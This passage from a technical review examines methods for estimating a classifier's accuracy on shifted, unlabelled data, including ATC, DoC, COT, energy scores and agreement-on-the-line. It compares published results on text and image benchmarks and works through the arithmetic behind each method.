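| Banking, 77 | 1.86 | 4.12 | 1.92 | 4.67 | 4.10 | 6.00 |

With two labels, every ATC score gave the same result, as the proof requires. ATC beat DoC in every setting on tweets. On Banking77, DoC had the lowest error in 8 of the 75 settings with more than two labels.

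Maaz and colleagues recommend maximum probability, mainly because the scores differ by only about 0.1 points and it takes the least time to compute. They admit that the time saved may be negligible compared with the time the model takes to process the texts.

The claim about 0.1 points doesn't hold for individual settings on Banking77. The best and worst ATC scores differ by 7 points with 11 intents and by nearly 3 with all 77. The statistical test behind the claim compares averages over all numbers of labels, so gains and losses can cancel. It also treats hundreds of thousands of bootstrap runs as data points, although all the runs for a given number of labels share one trained model and one test set. Adding runs therefore can't show how well the scores would work with another model.

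Maximum probability had the lowest error most often on the two larger tasks, in 39 of 75 settings on Banking77 and 7 of 18 on emoji, but in none of the four on Emotion. These counts are a rough guide because they treat tiny and large leads the same. On Banking77, for example, one of the two L² scores has nine wins and the other has two, though the scores are mathematically equivalent and differ only by rounding error. Maximum probability still seems a sensible default, given its record on tasks with many labels and its direct link to the chance of being right.

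Maaz and colleagues released the work as a preprint in June 2023, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists no conference or journal version.

### The limits of splitting one dataset

The main weakness of these experiments is that the source and target are splits of the same dataset. They can test sampling error and the choice of score, but not whether an estimator works on a new domain. If ATC is off by 0.9 points on emoji, the threshold transferred well between two similar sets of tweets, but that is little evidence that it would transfer from tweets to emails.

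Without a domain shift, validation accuracy is a much simpler estimate of test accuracy. The paper doesn't report its error. For six emotions, the published errors are consistent with a test set of 2,000 tweets. If the validation set was the same size and the model was 90% accurate, validation accuracy would differ from test accuracy by less than 1 point on average, even with bootstrap samples. The error of ATC with maximum probability was 1.33 points.

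ATC can be more precise than validation accuracy, but only if confidence separates wrong answers from right ones well. Let e be the model's error rate and r the share of its wrong answers that fall below the threshold. With no shift and large samples, the variance of ATC's estimation error is proportional to 2e(1 − r), and the variance for validation accuracy is proportional to e(1 − e). ATC is therefore more precise only when r is above (1 + e)/2. For a model with 10% error, this means more than 55% of the wrong answers must fall below the threshold.

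The errors on Banking77 are probably too large to be explained by sampling error. With 24 intents, the accuracy estimates from ATC with maximum probability were off by 16 points on average, and the middle 95% of the errors were between 8 and 24 points. The published errors are consistent with a test set of exactly 40 queries per intent, or 960 in this setting, which would give the measured accuracy a standard error of at most 1.6 points.

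One possible cause is label shift. If the validation set was a random fifth of the training set, it kept the training set's mix of intents, which may have been less even than the test set's. A model that does badly on rare intents would then score higher on the validation set than on the test set. Maaz and colleagues suggest only that Banking77 may be a more complicated dataset.

The number of labels is also confounded with the amount of training. Each model was trained for five passes over its data in batches of 256. A training set of 500 queries would give only ten updates, and a model for two intents may have had even fewer. The drop in error as the number of intents rises to 77 could come from better-trained models and larger test sets, so it doesn't show that ATC works better with more labels.

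The comparison also puts DoC at a disadvantage. The simple version of DoC would subtract a small change in confidence from the validation accuracy, but Maaz and colleagues used the validation data to fit a regression that predicts accuracy from differences in confidence. Such a regression needs domains with different accuracies, as in Elsahar and Gallé's experiments, and samples from one dataset provide little except noise. This probably explains why DoC missed by 36 points on average with two banking intents, and by as much as 95 in some runs.

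### Reviews by new people and comments about different groups

Garg and colleagues tested the estimators on two text datasets from WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. In Amazon-WILDS, the model predicts a star rating from one to five from the text of a review, and the target reviews come from people who wrote none of the training reviews. In CivilComments-WILDS, the model predicts whether an online comment is toxic, and the 18 target sets depend on whether a comment mentions each of eight groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. The models were again versions of DistilBERT.

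The experiment also included two estimators that Maaz and colleagues left out. One sorts source texts into ten bins by confidence, measures accuracy in each bin, and averages the results, weighting each bin by its share of target texts. With two bins split at a confidence of 0.84, the upper bin contains 8 book reviews, of which the classifier in the first table gets 7 right, and the lower bin contains 2, of which it gets 1 right. Six restaurant reviews fall in the upper bin and four in the lower, so the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 87.5 + 0.4 × 50 = 72.5%. The other estimator uses the rate at which two separately trained models disagree as the estimated error rate.

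Lu and colleagues later ran the same estimators on the same two datasets, also with DistilBERT, and added two methods of their own, COT and COTT. The table gives both papers' mean absolute errors, in points, after temperature scaling.

| Estimator | Amazon: Garg and colleagues | Amazon: Lu and colleagues | Comments: Garg and colleagues | Comments: Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 2.38 | 2.62 | 11.03 | 1.54 |
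| DoC | 2.28 | 2.35 | 10.99 | 0.96 |
| Confidence bins | 2.29 | 2.34 | 10.80 | 0.86 |
| Disagreement of two models | 17.87 | 17.04 | 16.65 | 8.70 |
| ATC, maximum | 1.62 | 1.63 | 7.14 | 2.30 |
| ATC, entropy | 1.59 | 1.54 | 7.14 | 2.30 |
| COT | not tested | 2.43 | not tested | 1.23 |
| COTT | not tested | 2.01 | not tested | 4.68 |

The two papers report similar results on Amazon reviews. ATC was the best estimator in both, with errors of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.3 for DoC. At an accuracy of 70%, estimating accuracy to within 1.6 points on average would take about 520 labelled target reviews, and 2.3 points would take about 260. However, there were only two target sets, and both came from the same kind of shift. The choice between maximum probability and entropy made very little difference.

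Calibration with temperature scaling reduced AC's error on these reviews from 8.01 points to 2.38. It reduced DoC's error only from 2.40 to 2.28, because DoC subtracts the source's mean confidence, which already removes any overconfidence that is the same in both domains.

The two papers' results on comments conflict. In Garg and colleagues' tests, ATC was clearly the best method, though its average error of 7 points is still poor. If a model's accuracy were 80%, labelling about 20 comments would give an equally good estimate. In Lu and colleagues' tests, ATC did worse than AC, DoC and the confidence bins, which all had errors of about 1.5 points or less.

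The results probably differ because the trained models or the target sets were different. Different implementations of ATC can't be the main reason, because AC is only a mean and its error also differs by more than 9 points. The choice of target sets could have a large effect. If a model's confidence is too high on comments that mention one group and too low on others, the errors partly cancel in a mixed set but count in full when each group has its own target set.

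The case for ATC on text is therefore rather weak, since it rests on a gain of about 0.7 points on one dataset and contradictory results on another. Because DoC and ATC use the same probabilities, it would be reasonable to compute both and treat a large gap between their estimates as a warning.

### Adding an assumption about the labels

Lu and colleagues observe that AC tends to overestimate accuracy, and does worst when the mix of labels a model predicts is far from the true mix. If a classifier labels 70% of reviews positive when only 50% are, at least 20% of its answers must be wrong, however high its confidence. The true mix in the target is unknown, so they assume it matches the mix in the source.

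Their method, confidence optimal transport (COT), assigns labels to the target texts in the source's proportions. With two labels, it chooses the assignment that minimizes the total probability the model gave to the labels it doesn't assign. Suppose half of the book reviews are positive, and the classifier gives four restaurant reviews probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 of being positive. The classifier predicts three positives and one negative, and AC estimates an error of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4)/4 = 25%.

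COT has to assign two positive and two negative labels. The lowest-cost assignment labels the texts at 0.9 and 0.8 positive and the other two negative, which gives an estimated error of (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.7 + 0.4)/4 = 35%. COT's error estimate is never lower than AC's, because AC lets each text keep its lowest-cost label. COTT adds a threshold, as ATC does. It sets the threshold so that the share of source texts with a cost at or above it equals the source error, then estimates the target error as the share of target texts at or above the same threshold.

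Assuming that the target has the same mix of labels as the source is risky for text. If three of the four restaurant reviews really are positive, the classifier's mix of labels is correct, but COT still raises the estimated error. Lu and colleagues blame this kind of label shift for COTT's estimation error of 4.68 points on CivilComments, where it overestimated how often the model was wrong. COTT was the most accurate method on most of their image datasets, but slightly worse than ATC on Amazon reviews. A company with outside information about the target's labels, such as the usual share of favourable restaurant reviews, could use that in place of the source's mix.

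## The same estimators on images and on text

Researchers developed ATC, DoC and the regression on Fréchet distance mainly for images, so these methods may work less well on text. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, ran the same estimators on both. Every estimator was worse at ranking test sets on text, and some were much worse. But the image and text tests differed in several other ways, which may explain much of the gap.

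### An estimator based on energy

Peng and colleagues also proposed a new estimator, which uses the logits directly instead of the softmax probabilities. The energy of an input x with logits z_j is

Z(x) = −log Σ exp(z_j)

Logits of 2 and 0 give an energy of −2.13, and logits of 12 and 10 give −12.13, although both pairs give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. Energy therefore reflects the overall size of the logits, which confidence does not. It tends to be lower for inputs the model gets right. On photographs with artificial fog, for example, average energy rose and accuracy fell as the fog got thicker.

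The average energy of a test set is already a usable score. The paper's preferred score, meta-distribution energy (MDE), applies a softmax across the N examples in the set:

MDE = −(1/N) Σ log [exp(Z_n) / Σ exp(Z_i)]

The formula measures how spread out the energies are, rather than their average. Two examples with energies of −2 and −4 give a score of 1.13, and so do energies of −8 and −10, while two energies of −3 give 0.69. The score also depends on the size of the test set. Including every example twice adds 0.69, so an analyst should compare sets of equal size. Sets of corrupted copies of the same photographs are always equal in size, but separately collected text datasets usually aren't.

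The paper includes a theorem meant to connect MDE to the model's loss, which measures how little probability the model gives to the right label. The theorem compares the two one example at a time. For a single example, the fraction in the formula is 1 and MDE is always 0, so the comparison gives information only about the loss. The case for MDE therefore depends on the experiments.

### Much lower correlations on text

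The image tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. For each CIFAR collection, Peng and colleagues used 95 shifted test sets, made by applying 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the same pictures. For TinyImageNet, they used 75 sets, made with 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths.

The text task was MNLI, the inference dataset on which McCoy and colleagues trained their BERT models. There were only 12 test sets, and other researchers had collected or written most of them for different purposes. The models were BERT and RoBERTa.

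The table shows the average rank correlation between each score and true accuracy.

| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.985 | 0.975 | 0.948 | 0.692 |
| Average entropy | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.931 | 0.766 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.985 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.552 |
| ATC | 0.956 | 0.980 | 0.988 | 0.647 |
| Agreement of two models | 0.987 | 0.978 | 0.977 | 0.717 |
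| Nuclear norm | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.992 | 0.668 |
| Average energy | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.987 | 0.808 |
| MDE | 0.989 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.850 |

Almost all of these scores work well enough on images, but some work much better than others on text. A score that did well on images did not necessarily do well on text. The nuclear norm, which is high when a model's predictions are confident and spread over many labels, was the best score on both CIFAR datasets and one of the worst on MNLI. This may be because MNLI has only three labels, which leaves little room for differences in spread.

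An earlier study, *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with the Projection Norm* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), found the same pattern. It introduced a method, related to reverse classification accuracy, that trains a fresh model on the tested model's answers and measures how far the fresh model's parameters end up from those of a reference model. The rank correlation of this distance with test error was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.727 on MNLI, compared with 0.989 and 0.717 for ATC. This is weak confirmation because the MNLI test sets were nearly the same.

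### How much twelve test sets can show

If the 12 test sets are a random sample of possible shifts, a correlation of 0.65 across them has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9. The ranking of the estimators on text is therefore quite uncertain, although testing them all on the same 12 sets makes the comparison more reliable. Chance is less likely to explain the gap between images and text, because if the true correlation were 0.98, a random sample of 12 sets would nearly always give a value above 0.9.

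But these sets are not a random sample, and a single unusual one can greatly lower the rank correlation. If an estimator puts 11 of the 12 sets in the right order but ranks the hardest one as the easiest, the correlation falls from 1 to 0.54, about the value for Fréchet distance on MNLI. With 95 sets, the same mistake would lower it only to 0.94.

One of the 12 sets is HANS, the trick pairs on which McCoy and colleagues tested those models. It is an obvious candidate for the unusual set, because a model that falls for the tricks may be very confident about its wrong answers. Recalculating the correlations with each set left out in turn would show how much one dataset matters, but Peng and colleagues don't report this.

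The spread of accuracies matters too, because test sets with nearly the same accuracy are hard to rank. Corrupting images at five strengths produces a wide range of accuracies almost automatically. The 12 text sets include both standard MNLI validation sets, on which a model usually has nearly the same accuracy, so the order of those two is mostly noise. One of them also comes from the same sources as the training data, so it hardly counts as shifted.

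Errors in percentage points don't have this weakness, and they give a different picture. Peng and colleagues also tested the estimators on naturally shifted datasets, meaning ones that people collected separately instead of making them by altering the source data. To turn MDE into an accuracy estimate, they fitted a straight line on the artificially shifted sets and applied it to the natural ones. These are the mean absolute errors, in points:

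| Estimator | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | ImageNet | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 8.61 | 10.90 | 12.75 | 16.08 |
| Fréchet distance | 8.47 | 11.05 | 11.77 | 16.98 |
| ATC | 8.15 | 11.37 | 11.51 | 15.77 |
| Nuclear norm | 3.42 | 3.84 | 8.63 | 8.44 |
| Average energy | 2.88 | 3.23 | 7.52 | 7.23 |
| MDE | 1.78 | 2.15 | 5.48 | 5.76 |

The three best estimators had about the same errors on MNLI as on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The other three did about 3 to 5 points worse on text than on ImageNet. So the size of the gap between images and text depends on the estimator and on the image dataset used for comparison.

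The text sets in this second test were also unusually hard. The task in QNLI is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, which is quite different from the task in MNLI. ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. MDE's error on ANLI was 8.42 points, which happened to match its error on a set of photographs chosen because they fooled an image classifier.

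### Altering a photograph and altering a sentence

A photograph of a ship still shows a ship after someone adds fog, blurs it slightly or rotates it by ten degrees. The strength of each change can vary smoothly, and as long as the ship remains recognizable, the label still applies without anyone having to check it. A researcher can therefore make as many labelled test sets as computing time allows.

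Deng and Zheng took this furthest. They wanted many datasets with the same classes but different kinds of pictures, found very few, and made their own. For photographs, they cut out the labelled objects and pasted them onto a patch of another picture, chosen at random for each dataset. They then applied three of six changes, including rotation, brightness and sharpness, at random strengths. This gave 1,600 datasets of everyday objects, and a similar procedure gave 3,000 datasets of handwritten digits. A straight line fitted to predict accuracy from distance was fairly stable with as few as 50 of them.

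Sentences are harder to change gradually than images. Fog affects all parts of a picture alike, but the label of a sentence may depend on a single word. For example, "The waiter brought the soup" implies "The waiter brought food", but replacing "brought" with "forgot" in the first sentence removes the implication. There is no sentence halfway between the two versions, and an edit to only a few characters or words can change the label.

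Spelling mistakes are among the safer edits to text. They are probably the closest thing to blur in images, since a program can misspell 5% of the words or 50%, and moderate amounts usually leave the meaning clear. Four of the 12 MNLI sets come from a collection of stress tests that covers spelling errors, sentences of very different lengths, pairs with many words in common, and antonyms. But in the antonym test, replacing a word with its opposite is meant to create a contradiction, so the edit determines the label instead of preserving it.

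Peng and colleagues call all 12 sets "synthetic", but several are separate collections of sentences written by people. These can differ from MNLI in topic, style, the mix of labels and even the number of labels (HANS has only two). Corrupting a fixed set of photographs changes none of these except, loosely, the style, so the image tests contain no label shift, while the text tests may contain a lot.

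In a separate experiment on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures, Peng and colleagues removed pictures to make some classes rarer than others. MDE coped with moderate imbalance, but its estimates became seriously worse once the rarest class was at most a fifth as common as the most common one. This weakness alone could lower its scores on unbalanced text datasets, even if text were otherwise no harder than images.

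### When the image shift is natural

If artificial corruption makes the image tests easy for distance-based estimates, those estimates should be less accurate on images with natural shifts. In Deng and Zheng's results, for example, the classifier was 93.4% accurate on Caltech, a set of photographs with plain backgrounds, but a linear fit on Fréchet distance predicted 79.8%. The plain backgrounds made the pictures easy to classify but also very different from the cluttered training photographs. Dish names in restaurant reviews can make distance a poor guide to accuracy in much the same way.

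A small neural network that also used the means and covariances of the embeddings did better, estimating 89.4% for Caltech. But simply taking the share of pictures with a confidence above 0.7 gave 93.3%. The 0.7 threshold was a lucky choice, since 0.9 gave 87.7%, and the same approach failed badly on digits.

Guillory and colleagues tested the point with 12 networks trained on ImageNet. For each network, they used 11 kinds of corruption to fit lines that predict the loss of accuracy from a signal. They then applied the lines to eight other kinds of corruption and to six natural shifts, which included sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and newly collected photographs. The methods in the first two rows of the table need no fitted line, and neither does the simple version of DoC.

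| Signal | New corruptions: error in points | Natural shifts: error in points |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change in accuracy | 32.8 | 23.4 |
| Average confidence | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Proxy A-distance | 5.2 | 33.5 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 4.9 | 10.4 |
| Fréchet distance | 3.8 | 11.3 |
| DoC, simple | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| DoC, with a fitted line | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Fréchet distance was slightly the best signal on new corruptions, but its error tripled on natural shifts, exceeding that of average confidence. The proxy A-distance did worse than assuming no change. The error of DoC with a fitted line barely rose. Guillory and colleagues say DoC cut the error of average confidence by 46%, from 9.2 points to 5.0. Their detailed results give 8.7 for average confidence, which would make the reduction 43%.

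So distances can fail on images too, under the kind of shift most like a move from book reviews to restaurant reviews. This doesn't fully explain the low correlations on MNLI, because Guillory and colleagues measured errors in points, and a signal with large errors can still rank datasets well. The proxy A-distance, for example, was fairly strongly correlated with the loss of accuracy on natural shifts, but it predicted that loss poorly because the lines fitted on corruptions had the wrong slope or level.

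DoC did poorly on photographs selected to fool a classifier, where its error was 39 points even with the fitted line. It also did worse than Fréchet distance when Guillory and colleagues fitted the lines on natural shifts and tested them on the eight corruptions, with an error of 9.6 points against 4.5. The results therefore support DoC for fitting a line on artificial shifts and predicting accuracy on natural ones, which is what an analyst with only source labels would need to do. Such an analyst could add different amounts of misspelling to labelled book reviews and fit a line to the results, but would be unwise to trust that line for restaurant reviews if the signal were Fréchet distance.

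### Newer comparisons

Few recent studies cover both images and text. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compares 12 estimators on four groups of image datasets but no text. *ODD* (2025), which refines Rosenfeld and Garg's method of training a critic, is tested on image benchmarks and one text dataset, CivilComments.

The most useful study here is *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025), which tested the confidence-based estimators on eight image benchmarks and on the Amazon reviews that Garg and colleagues had used. The table shows the mean absolute errors, in points, on some of these datasets.

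| Test data | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews, first set | 3.70 | 2.16 | 5.90 |
| Amazon reviews, second set | 4.19 | 2.65 | 5.82 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 6.57 | 6.44 | 2.28 |
| CIFAR-10.1, newly collected | 4.82 | 4.69 | 1.27 |
| ImageNet-V2, newly collected | 3.63 | 2.68 | 0.75 |
| Office-31, new domains | 38.67 | 34.47 | 41.55 |

DoC did better on reviews than on seven of the eight image benchmarks, but ATC did worse on reviews than on six of them, so it is hard to conclude that text is harder in general. The reviews are also a mild test, since only the reviewers changed and not the products. In Office-31, where the same office objects appear in different kinds of pictures, all three estimators failed completely.

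ATC's errors on reviews varied widely between the three training runs, with a standard deviation of nearly 8 points. Two runs with errors of about 1.5 points and one with an error near 15 would produce such figures. The two low errors would fit the errors of about 1.6 points that Garg and colleagues and Lu and colleagues found for ATC on the same reviews. The variation between runs is a reason to be careful with ATC when only one trained model is available.

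Like the energy score, Liu and colleagues' own method uses logits. It learns a set of reference points from labelled source data, and each one raises or lowers the estimated chance that a prediction with similar logits is right. Its errors on reviews were only about 1 point. Its error on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 4.2 points, worse than ATC's.

The best evidence on what makes a shift difficult comes only from images. Li and colleagues, who combine the tested model's predictions with those of an outside model, also report results for the standard estimators. Average confidence, DoC and ATC all had smaller errors on natural shifts than on corruptions for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but larger errors for TinyImageNet, so natural shifts are not always harder than artificial ones.

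A clearer difference appears in four benchmarks with broad classes such as "dog". The model learns each class from some of its subgroups, such as certain breeds, and the test pictures show either the same subgroups or new ones. Both kinds of test include natural shifts and corruptions, so the main difference is whether the content is new. Across the four benchmarks, the mean error of average confidence rose from 10 points on familiar subgroups to 20 on new ones. DoC's rose from about 10 to 21, and ATC's from 6 to 10.

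Moving from text about books to text about restaurants is much more like adding new dog breeds to an image test set than like adding fog to pictures of familiar breeds. New content is therefore a plausible reason for much of the gap between the image and text results. Text could also be harder for other reasons, such as the effect of single words on a label. Two comparisons could help separate these explanations, but none of these studies makes them. The first would compare results on MNLI pairs misspelled at five strengths with results on blurred pictures. The second would compare results on separately collected text and image datasets, using equal numbers of test sets with similar spreads of accuracy.

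## Question answering and inference: confidence against agreement between models

A confidence-based estimate uses the probabilities of a single model. With several models for the same task, one can also count how often they give the same answer, which requires neither labels nor probabilities. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) compared the two approaches on question answering and natural language inference. A method based on agreement was the most accurate on five of the six text shifts, but it depends on having models that differ in the right way.

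### Two lines with the same slope

The simplest method uses the rate at which two models agree as an estimate of their accuracy. Suppose two sentiment classifiers are each wrong on a share p of reviews, and both are wrong on a share s. With two labels, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their agreement is 1 − 2p + 2s. This equals their accuracy, 1 − p, only if s = p/2, meaning that each model shares half of its mistakes with the other, and there is no general reason to expect that.

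Agreement-on-the-line builds on an earlier finding called accuracy-on-the-line. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) plotted the target accuracy of many image models against their source accuracy. On many datasets the points fell close to a straight line, whatever the models' architecture, training time or amount of training data. The line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires target labels.

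Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, made the same comparison for the agreement between pairs of models. Where the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. On satellite photographs, for example, the slopes were 0.952 and 0.954. On images of tissue, neither line fitted well, with an R-squared of 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement. An analyst can fit the agreement line without target labels, then use it to estimate accuracy and to check whether to trust that estimate. The slopes matched for neural networks but not for older models, such as random forests.

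The lines are straighter after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. It converts a share into the point on a standard normal distribution that has this share below it, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% about 2. The transform stretches the ends of the scale. A rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly three times as much as one from 50% to 55%. The method assumes that one slope a and one intercept b fit both relations:

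Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Suppose the bookseller has three sentiment classifiers, X, Y and Z, which are right on 92%, 90% and 86% of held-out book reviews. The table shows how often each pair agrees.

| Pair | Agreement on book reviews | After probit | Agreement on restaurant reviews | After probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
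| X and Y | 94% | 1.555 | 88% | 1.175 |
| X and Z | 90% | 1.282 | 81% | 0.878 |
| Y and Z | 88% | 1.175 | 78% | 0.772 |

A line fitted to the three points has a slope of 1.066 and an intercept of −0.484. X's source accuracy of 92% is 1.405 after the transform, and 1.066 × 1.405 − 0.484 = 1.014. Converting this back gives an estimated accuracy of 84.5% for X on restaurant reviews. The estimates for Y and Z are 81.1% and 74.8%.

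Baek and colleagues call this version ALine-S. Their other version, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the target. For each pair, with every quantity after the probit transform,

mean target accuracy = target agreement + a · (mean source accuracy − source agreement)

The method needs at least three models, because three models form three pairs, which give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. Here it estimates accuracies of 84.3%, 81.4% and 74.7%, almost the same as before because the points lie close to the line.

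The estimate in this example is right only if the mistakes all three classifiers share increase roughly in proportion to the mistakes just one of them makes. On book reviews, all three are wrong on 6% of the reviews and just one is wrong on 14%. Suppose that whenever one classifier disagrees with the other two, it is wrong. The agreements on restaurant reviews then imply that X is wrong alone on 4.5% of them, Y on 7.5% and Z on 14.5%, but how often all three are wrong can't be worked out from the agreements. If all three are wrong on 11% of the restaurant reviews, X's accuracy is 84.5%, as estimated. If they are all wrong on 20%, X's accuracy is 75.5%, although every agreement is the same.

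### When the answer is a span of text

The question-answering models were trained on SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Each question comes with a Wikipedia passage, and the model must mark the span of words that answers it. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built SQuAD-Shifts, four new test sets of about 8,000 to 10,000 questions each. They closely followed SQuAD's original procedure but took the passages from other Wikipedia articles, the *New York Times*, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

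The two standard scores are exact match and F1. Exact match is the share of answers identical to a reference answer given by people. F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. If the reference is "cast iron pan" and the model answers "iron pan", all the model's words are in the reference but they cover only two of its three words, so F1 is 2 × 1 × ⅔ / (1 + ⅔) = 0.8, while exact match is 0.

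Across more than 100 models, F1 fell by an average of 3.8 points on news, 14.0 on Reddit and 17.4 on Amazon. The new questions were not much harder for people. When the researchers answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, their scores fell by 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points.

Confidence is awkward to define for such answers. The model gives each position in the passage a probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end, and its confidence in a span is the product of the two. Suppose a passage mentions a red kettle and later a steel toaster, and the model gives "red" and "steel" a 50% chance each of being the start, and "kettle" and "toaster" a 50% chance each of being the end. Its confidence in each sensible answer is then 25%. The remaining 50% is split equally between the long span from "red" to "toaster" and an impossible span that starts at "steel" and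 ends at "kettle".

Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If the model splits its probability evenly between "cast iron pan" and "iron pan", its confidence is 50%. But people gave several reference answers to each question, and if both versions are among them, either one counts as correct.

This confidence also doesn't measure F1 directly, because it is the chance that a whole span is right. Saxena and colleagues therefore used the confidence methods to estimate exact match, calibrating them with separate temperatures for the start and end of the span. Agreement extends easily to F1, since one can score one model's answer using another's as the reference.

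### The errors

Saxena and colleagues fine-tuned 11 pretrained models, training them further on labelled examples of the task. The models were four sizes of GPT-2, three sizes of OPT, GPT-Neo, Llama 2, and Alpaca and Vicuna, which are both derived from Llama. The largest have 7 billion parameters, and all 11 date from 2023 or earlier.

The inference models were trained on MNLI, the dataset on which estimators ranked test sets much less well than on images. According to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017), MNLI's test pairs come from ten kinds of text, only five of which appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five and the "mismatched" set covers the others. The other target was SNLI, an older dataset with the same three labels. The first sentence in each SNLI pair is a photo caption, according to *Testing the Generalization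 Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks* (2018).

The table gives mean errors as a percentage of the true score. DoC is the simple version, without a regression on other domains.

| Target | ALine-D | ALine-S | Agreement read as accuracy | DoC | ATC | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD: new Wikipedia | 6.3 | 6.6 | 25.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 | 26.0 |
| SQuAD: news | 1.6 | 1.8 | 23.5 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 26.0 |
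| SQuAD: Reddit | 3.6 | 3.5 | 26.6 | 9.2 | 19.1 | 30.9 |
| SQuAD: Amazon | 3.6 | 4.9 | 26.5 | 7.3 | 24.4 | 34.9 |
| MNLI: mismatched | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 12.0 | 0.6 |
| MNLI to SNLI | 2.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 8.4 | 6.3 | 3.8 |

If the true exact match on Amazon passages were 60%, a relative error of 3.6% would be about 2.2 points. Labelling roughly 325 questions would give an equally good estimate. DoC's relative error of 7.3% would correspond to labelling about 80 questions, and ATC's error to labelling only 7.

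None of the three confidence methods was best on every dataset. DoC was best on news, Reddit, Amazon and mismatched MNLI, ATC was best on new Wikipedia passages, and AC was best on SNLI. A user without target labels couldn't have known which to choose.

AC's large errors on question answering come mostly from how it measures confidence, not from domain shift. They are already 26% on new Wikipedia passages, which hardly differ from the training passages. Temperature scaling usually brings AC's and DoC's estimates close together, but here they differed by at least 18% of the target score on average. We would expect such a gap if a span's confidence doesn't measure its chance of counting as correct.

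ATC's 12% error on mismatched MNLI is harder to explain. AC and DoC were both within 1%, so mean confidence and accuracy must have changed by similar, probably small, amounts. ATC could still be wrong if many texts crossed the threshold, or if many had almost identical confidences near it. The implementation could also be faulty. Saxena and colleagues don't discuss the error.

The comparison lacks the simple baseline of assuming that the score doesn't change. In the tests by Miller, Krauth and colleagues, scores on the old and new Wikipedia sets differed by an average of only 1.5 F1 points, which is 2% to 3% of a score between 50 and 75. If the newer models behaved similarly, assuming no change would have beaten every method in the table on Wikipedia passages. The gains on Reddit and Amazon are more convincing because scores fell much further there.

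Reporting errors as percentages may also make agreement look slightly better relative to the confidence methods. If the agreement results are for F1 and the confidence results are for exact match, which is never higher than F1, the same miss in points is a larger percentage for the confidence methods. For example, a miss of 3 points is 5% of an F1 of 60 but 6% of an exact match of 50. This effect is far too small to explain the difference between 3.6% and 24.4%.

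### Models that differ in the right way

These results come from many models with different pretraining. A company is more likely to have one pretrained model, which it can fine-tune several times. Saxena and colleagues tried three ways to make the fine-tuned copies differ: giving each a different random final layer, showing each the training data in a different order, or training each on a different random subset of the data. They also stopped the runs at different points, because models with nearly equal scores would form a cluster of points that doesn't determine a slope.

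The table shows the percentage errors of ALine-D for each kind of variation. The subsets contained 10% of the training data.

| Pretrained model and target | Random final layer | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, Amazon | 6.3 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| GPT-2 Medium, Reddit | 3.5 | 9.6 | 13.9 |
| OPT-125M, Amazon | 6.5 | 11.4 | 11.2 |
| BERT, Amazon | 14.7 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| BERT, Reddit | 8.6 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
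| GPT-2 Medium with only the final layer trained, SNLI | 5.9 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Randomly initializing the final layer usually worked best. With the other two kinds of variation, the models shared too many mistakes because they had been only lightly fine-tuned from the same starting point. They agreed nearly as often on the target as on the source, so the agreement line stayed close to the diagonal and the estimates missed much of the fall in accuracy.

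Saxena and colleagues offer no theory of why the final layer matters so much, but the way such layers learn suggests a reason. Suppose the pretrained part of the model is frozen, and one number in its embeddings is zero for every Wikipedia passage but large for passages with slang. Training on Wikipedia never changes the final layer's weight on that number, because the number is always zero there. If all copies start with the same final layer, they keep the same weight and treat slang the same way, whatever the order or selection of the training data. If each copy starts with a random final layer, the weights differ, so the copies disagree on Reddit passages with slang. This can explain why agreement falls in a new domain, but not why it falls by an amount that matches the fall in accuracy.

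The finding has exceptions. In the last row of the table, data subsets did slightly better than random final layers. When GPT-2 wrote out its answers instead of marking a span, all three kinds of variation worked about equally well. On Amazon passages, for example, ALine-S had an error of 13.9% with random starting weights, 12.1% with reordered data and 16.4% with subsets. Saxena and colleagues think the huge number of possible answers already makes the models differ enough.

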